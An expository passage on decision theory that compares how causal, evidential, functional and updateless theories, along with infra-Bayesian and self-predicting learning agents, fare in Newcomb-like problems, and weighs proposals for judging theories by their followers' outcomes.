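In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy. But it had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the forecast depends on p. With nothing unknown, the worst case is the same as the average, and any program that compared policies with this formula would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues say their agent outperforms classical decision theories on this problem, but they did not simulate a causal or evidential agent on it. They accept that an evidential agent would also take one box, and object only that it would do so for the wrong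 reason.

Worst-case scoring does make a difference in their other experiments, but there the environment doesn't respond to the policy. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine sometimes costs the player 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that assumed only 1 percent were risky had a rate of 65 percent, while one with the correct assumption did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall from the best policy of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that always picked the machine it rated higher.

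Each of these problems has a single situation and a few possible outcomes. The agents in these experiments never learn how a predictor responds to them, which a driverless car would have to do.

### Predicting oneself along with the world

Meulemans and colleagues keep the choice between single acts but change what an agent can infer from them. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and revises them only when it observes something. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes a policy for the agent as well as its surroundings. If λ is such a universe and h is the history so far, considering an act a changes the agent's beliefs to

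P(λ | h, a) ∝ P(λ | h) · P(a | h, λ).

Considering an act therefore gives more weight to universes in which the agent would perform it. If those universes also tend to contain other agents that would do the same, the act is evidence about what the others will do. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection for a policy π and environment ν by

log [P(π, ν) / (P(π) · P(ν))].

If this is zero for every universe, the agent's own acts give it no evidence about its surroundings, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

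In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma of Maria and her copy, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. If the other is a copy, cooperating is better by 1, because both get 2 instead of 1. If the other player's policy is unrelated, defecting is better by 1. So each agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

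Suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that the other is a copy. Suppose also that an unrelated policy would defect in the first round with probability 0.5, in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.3, and in all of the first three with probability 0.2. Both agents begin by defecting, and every matching move is evidence that they are copies.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
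|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

The two agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if 30 percent of unrelated policies always defected, the probability they assign to playing a copy would never rise above 0.45, and they would defect forever. The same two programs can therefore cooperate or defect, depending on their starting beliefs. A causal agent would defect even after it came to believe it was playing a copy.

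Meulemans and colleagues say that this captures some of the central ideas of functional decision theory (FDT) without its most problematic part, reasoning about outputs that a program doesn't give. Their agent doesn't know which program it is running, so it can estimate what is likely if it is running one that cooperates. This requires only an ordinary conditional probability and is close to Schwarz's suggestion of supposing that one is a certain kind of agent.

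The claim holds as long as the agent is uncertain what it will do. Once it is sure, it needs extra assumptions about the acts it won't perform, as in the five-and-ten problem. The approach also doesn't reproduce all of FDT's advice. If the boxes were transparent, the agent would take both, as other evidential agents that judge single acts would.

Treating acts as evidence also gives an agent a new way to get stuck with a bad policy, because it may take any departure from that policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, some starting beliefs make an agent stick to that policy. Forced exploration could correct such beliefs, but it might also do the agent irreparable harm. Their ideal agents are also impossible to compute, and must share the same idealized source of predictions to predict one another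 consistently.

### Reward and regret

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by acting differently with everything else unchanged. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, a learner that always takes one box earns 10 a round but has a regret of 5, because also taking the other box would have added 5. A learner that always takes both earns 5 and has no regret. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) rejects low regret as a requirement of rationality, partly because meeting it can mean minimizing the reward one actually gets. The learner it proposes comes to take one box, and its choices generally match those of evidential decision theory.

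Whether to judge acts or policies is therefore a practical choice for anyone designing a learner. Training for low regret in this problem produces a two-boxer, and comparing the average earnings of whole policies produces a one-boxer. But the designer chooses the measure before training starts, so the outcome can't show which measure is the right standard of rationality. Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about where certain algorithms can end up, but they treat it as an open question among philosophers whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable.

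Repetition also removes much of the philosophers' dispute, which is about Maria's single choice in May, after the forecast. The predictor in these models responds to the learner's current policy in every round, so the learner is always in Maria's position in March, before the forecast, when even a causal theorist can recommend one-boxing.

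## Can a decision theory be judged by how well its followers do?

A natural way to compare decision theories is to compare their followers' average earnings, as one can do with learning programs. On this proposal, the best theory is the one whose followers end up best off. This might settle disputes that people have been unable to settle by intuition for decades.

The economist Thomas Schelling judged rules by their results in a simple game. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players should pick at random, which makes them match half the time. But a large majority of people say heads. If 80 percent do, two players match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.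 Greene extends this idea to decision theories.

Comparing decision theories by how well their followers do requires a list of problems, a weight for each one, and an account of what it means to follow a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT). In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If she faced Newcomb's problem with an opaque box filled by a long-dead predictor, and MacAskill didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed evidential decision theory (EDT) or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed causal decision theory (CDT). If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed anything but FDT. He adds that no human brain could do the calculations for any of these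 theories at every moment, so the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rules of thumb.

### Newcomb's Revenge

One-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem, but it is easy to describe a problem in which they stay poor. Schwarz's version, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is called Newcomb's Revenge. The transparent box again holds $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original problem. She has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she thinks you would take both boxes there, and nothing if she thinks you would take only the opaque one.

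Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who would take only one in Newcomb's problem. If the forecasts are always right, the winnings are as follows.

| Choice in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose a fraction n of the problems someone faces are Newcomb's problem and the rest are Newcomb's Revenge. Being a one-boxer is then better on average if

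n × 1,000,000 + (1 − n) × 1,000 > n × 1,000 + (1 − n) × 1,001,000,

which is true when n is above about 0.50025. So the ranking depends almost entirely on which problem is more common.

Schwarz devised the case to answer people who think we should all commit ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor. He agrees that someone who knows the predictor is coming should commit herself if she can. But he finds his case and Newcomb's equally far-fetched, so without more information about the world, nobody can say whether a general commitment to one-boxing would leave us better off.

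### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, but they claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across "fair" problems. They call a problem fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and her results depend only on how she behaves in that problem. Greene's looser condition requires only that the rewards make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory.

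| Problem | What earns the million | Fair according to Yudkowsky and Soares? | Meets Greene's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A forecast of one-boxing here | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's Revenge | A forecast of two-boxing in a different problem | No | Yes |
| A prize for followers of EDT | Following EDT | No | No |

The prize for followers of EDT is the easiest to exclude, because we can't learn from it how well EDT guides choices, just as we couldn't learn how well a flu medicine works by poisoning everyone who takes it.

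Newcomb's Revenge is harder to exclude. Schwarz thinks it is as fair as Newcomb's problem, because in both the demon pays people for how they are disposed to act in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of FDT can answer that in Newcomb's problem the demon predicts the choice the agent is now making, so she can get the million by predictably one-boxing, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge no way of choosing between the boxes in front of her would have got her the million.

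This answer depends on what we count as one problem. Suppose a demon examines Maria and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether she will face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge. If we count the whole arrangement as one problem, the outcome depends only on the coin and Maria's policy, so the arrangement seems fair. Before the toss, a policy of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $500,500, while two-boxing is worth $501,000. An updateless chooser who knew about the coin would therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of FDT can hardly object to counting situations that didn't arise, because they do so themselves when the boxes are transparent.

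In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behavior. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the winnings depend partly on what is already in the box, which the chooser can't control. If the dependence is evidential instead, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz grants that FDT may usually win on some reading of "depend", but he thinks that reading would be tailored to FDT.

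Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they have no precise definition of a fair problem. Their example resembles a game in which the host pays people to disobey a particular program. If the program is a copy of an FDT agent, that agent always loses because it does whatever the program does, even though the payoff depends only on behavior. They would like to compare this result with a causal agent's result in a matching game, where the program is a copy of the causal agent, but they know of no general way to construct the matching game.

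### How common are these problems?

A commenter on Schwarz's post defends one-boxing without relying on fairness. The commenter argues that everyday life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem, in which people guess at one another's character to decide whom to trust with money, secrets or power. On this view, trustworthy people do well in these situations, and demons who reward people for being untrustworthy in other situations are rare.

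Schwarz replies that such cases are common only if people care about nothing except money, pleasure or time in prison. Real people also care about one another, about their integrity and about punishing unfair offers. In the prisoner's dilemma of Maria and her copy, for example, if a player values the other's payoff as much as her own, she gains 1 by cooperating whatever the other does, so she can cooperate and still follow CDT.

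If Schwarz wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would therefore make it follow causal decision theory and care what happens to others. That may be good engineering, but it changes the agent's goals as well as its theory, and a test of theories should hold goals fixed. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he doesn't think this would make FDT's advice correct. For instance, he thinks it is irrelevant to someone who has already received a blackmail threat that people who refuse to pay receive fewer threats.

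The commenter is probably right that revenge cases are rare, and their rarity is a good reason to teach children to be trustworthy. But this rarity is a fact about our world, and it supports one-boxing only to the extent that the problems people actually meet resemble Newcomb's. Being trustworthy with a lender doesn't require a general rule for dealing with every possible predictor.

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

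A theory can also do badly by its own standard. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite its program on June 1. It expects two predictors, each 99 percent accurate, to offer it Newcomb's boxes in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | The first predictor examines the agent and fills or leaves empty its opaque box |
| June 1 | The agent can rewrite its program |
| July 1 | The second predictor examines the agent and does the same |
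| August | The agent chooses from each predictor's boxes |

On June 1, the agent can still influence the second predictor's July forecast. With that predictor, a program that takes one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one that takes both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. But the first predictor's May forecast is already fixed, so taking both of that predictor's boxes gets the agent $1,000 more, whatever is in the opaque one. The agent therefore installs a program that takes one box if the forecast came after June 1 and both boxes if it came before.

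An accurate first predictor will have foreseen this and left its box empty. The agent averages $11,000 from the first predictor and $990,000 from the second, although the offers differ only in date. An agent that was always going to take one box from both would average $1,980,000 in total. An evidential agent rewriting itself on June 1 would choose to take one box from both, because its choice of program would also be evidence about the May forecast.

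Brian Skyrms asked when a decision rule recommends itself. Choosing a rule for a series of decisions is also a decision, so one can apply the rule to that choice. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, given certain beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule rates highest.

A good rule can fail this test because the agent expects to forget something or to change her desires. Someone may know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better with a strategy of always betting on heads than by following any sensible rule once she has forgotten. Someone who now cares about everyone's happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would also prefer to fix her later choices now. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep the same desires and follow their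 rule reliably.

Even with these restrictions, both standard theories fail. When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential chooser who has not yet looked inside rates a strategy of one-boxing above her own. In Satan's Apple, a causal chooser expects to take every piece and be expelled from Eden, so she rates a strategy of stopping after 100 pieces above her own. Both theories would pass if their followers could bind themselves, but Meacham rejects that excuse and takes the failures as a reason to look for another rule.

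A causal theorist can answer, as Parfit answered Gauthier, that it may be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. The agent's act of rewriting its program on June 1 has good effects, so CDT correctly recommends it. If the agent couldn't rewrite itself, taking one box in August would have no effect except to cost it $1,000.

Any decision theory, including FDT, will tell its followers to switch to another theory if the prize for switching is large enough. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. For example, an FDT agent that had received a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. Without a definition of fairness, it is hard to tell which problems the claim covers.

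A terrible theory can also pass the test of recommending itself. In everyday problems, the proof that the best acts make up the best policy also shows that the worst acts make up the worst one. So if people followed a rule of minimizing expected utility, their strategy would rank highest by that rule. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a theory is right. Failing it is a more serious mark against a theory when agents can foresee the loss and nobody is rewarding or punishing them for their theory, as in Satan's Apple. But even there, a theorist who judges only acts can deny that a theory has to produce good sequences of acts.

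### Whose beliefs, and from when?

A good theory can produce bad results for someone with false beliefs, so Greene sets his imagined experiments in a world where the agent's beliefs are accurate. He describes everything she believes that bears on the decision, makes the real chances match her probabilities, and works out how followers of each theory would do on average. If Maria is 90 percent confident that the predictor will be right whatever she chooses, he tests the theories in a world where it is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers.

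In the smoking lesion problem, Susan believes that neither her act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. In Greene's imagined experiment, the lesion is therefore equally common among followers of each theory. Those whose theory tells them not to smoke miss the pleasure of smoking and get cancer just as often. Greene also gives the agents unlimited time and intelligence, unless he wants to know which theory suits people who lack them. Some beliefs may be too vague to turn into an experiment, but he thinks this doesn't undermine the results of the experiments that are possible.

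Greene chooses to start the experiment when the agent can first adopt a theory, so that it captures all the theory's effects. If the predictor made its forecast before Maria was born, changing her theory can't affect the forecast. Greene says that someone who studies such cases is testing whatever produces agents, not the theories the agents use.

The starting point also causes trouble for Meacham's cohesive decision theory if it is interpreted causally. Suppose the forecast was made at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent without any evidence would not know whether the forecast had happened yet. If it hasn't, planning to one-box is better by $999,000 with a perfect predictor, and if it has, planning to two-box is better by $1,000. She should therefore plan to one-box if she assigns a probability above 0.001 to the forecast being in the future. Greene doubts that there is any definite probability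 for her to use.

Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, offers a more definite measure, the expected value of a policy according to the agent's initial probabilities. He says that updateless decision theory (UDT) "gets the most utility" in this sense. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. For the bomb in the left-hand box, this means counting everyone who would take that box and never see a bomb. MacAskill objects that if Maria once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, she should not choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy, even by her initial probabilities, is to choose whichever she turns out to like. His measure is clear, at least for one agent without mathematical uncertainty. But UDT does best by this measure because it consists of maximizing it, just as a causal chooser does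 best by the causal value of her acts.

Justin Fisher tries to avoid this deadlock in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. His theory, a repaired version of Gauthier's, judges acts by whether they come from dispositions that serve agents well. Fisher accepts that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer it to CDT. He argues instead that it better serves the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality. This kind of argument is promising, but those purposes vary. Dispositions matter most when we decide what to teach or whom to trust. When we advise someone whose box is already full or empty, it is less obvious that we should assess anything but the act.

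### Imposing a theory on everyone

The statistician Arvid Sjölander proposes an explicit measure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the standpoint of an official who could get a whole population to adopt a theory, for instance through education. The score of a theory d is

E(U(d)),

the average utility that people would have if everyone followed d. This is the result of an intervention, so it can differ from how the theory's present followers are doing.

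Sjölander also introduces "personal decision theory", under which each agent chooses the act that would be best for that agent. He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose 60 percent of people would be better off smoking and 40 percent would be better off not smoking. A good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person makes the right choice and the average is 1.

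He proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory if agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as EDT.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because in personal decision theory, having correct beliefs means knowing exactly what would happen to you if you performed each act. People who know this and choose accordingly will naturally do best. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors already take CDT to be about the individual's own utility.

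Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because a theory can affect the forecast as well as the act. Let x be the sum in the transparent box and z the sum that may be in the opaque one. A theory's score is then

E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × [1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under d)].

With correct beliefs and a sufficiently accurate predictor, followers of CDT and personal decision theory take both boxes, while followers of EDT take one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. CDT scores higher if

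Δ < x/z,

which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. If the predictor studies how people reason, Δ may be close to 1 and EDT wins easily. If it uses only birthplace and height, Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. Greene's experiment on decision theories turns on the same causal question.

A theory that randomizes can sometimes do better than always taking one box or always taking both. Suppose its followers take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². The best p is 0.0005, which beats always taking one box by an average of 25 cents. Sjölander finds such theories by looking for the value of p where the average payoff levels off. But that value can also be the worst choice. If the probability of a two-boxing forecast is 2p − p², the average payoff levels off at p = 0.9995, where it is at its lowest, $999.75.

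His model treats agents as independent, so it leaves out cases where it matters whether one person or everyone changes theory. In Neal's Toronto example, the predictor fills everyone's box if most residents would take only one box. Changing one resident's theory has no effect on the majority, so she does better with a theory that recommends taking both boxes. If an official changed everyone's theory before the prediction, each resident would get $1,000,000 if the new theory recommended taking one box and $1,000 if it recommended taking both.

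Schwarz's Procreation case, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, has a similar structure. A woman is deciding whether to have children, which would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose existing is worth 100 to her, having children would reduce that by 40, and she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she would never have existed if FDT advised against having children. Under FDT, having children is worth 60 and not having them is worth 50, so she has them. If she followed CDT instead, she would have no children and keep the full 100, so CDT is better for her as an individual. But if her father had also followed CDT, he would have had no children, and she would not exist.

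### Is there a best theory at all?

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes from results like these that arguing over the best decision theory is like arguing over the best programming language. It lists eight things that "this theory does better" could mean and argues that no single theory wins on all of them. If a miracle overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice, two-boxing would pay more, because the forecast would no longer have to match the act. But people who in fact take one box are richer than people who in fact take two. If we instead compare people who adopt different theories, or programmers who build agents to follow them, the answer depends on which demons exist.

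The essay uses the example of "Floating Decision Theory" to warn against trusting intuition here. This theory advises people who have fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground, which would have the better outcome but isn't an option. The essay argues that choosing against a perfect forecast is impossible in a similar way, so we can't compare theories until we say what we imagine when we suppose that someone makes such a choice.

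A commenter replies that people once had many ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, until modern chemistry replaced them with a much better one, and that decision theory might make similar progress. Another points out that mathematicians can prove some models of computation more powerful than others, even though none is the "true" one. Similarly, one decision theory might do at least as well as another on every problem in some list and better on a few. Such a ranking would be objective once the list was fixed, and a designer who knows where an agent will work may have good reasons to choose a particular list.

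No theory can do best on every list of decision problems, since one can always add a problem in which its followers do badly. But this rules out a correct theory only if what makes a theory correct is how much its followers win. Schwarz rejects that standard. He thinks the rational act is the one with the best expected consequences in the chooser's actual situation, even if people who choose that way are often poorer.
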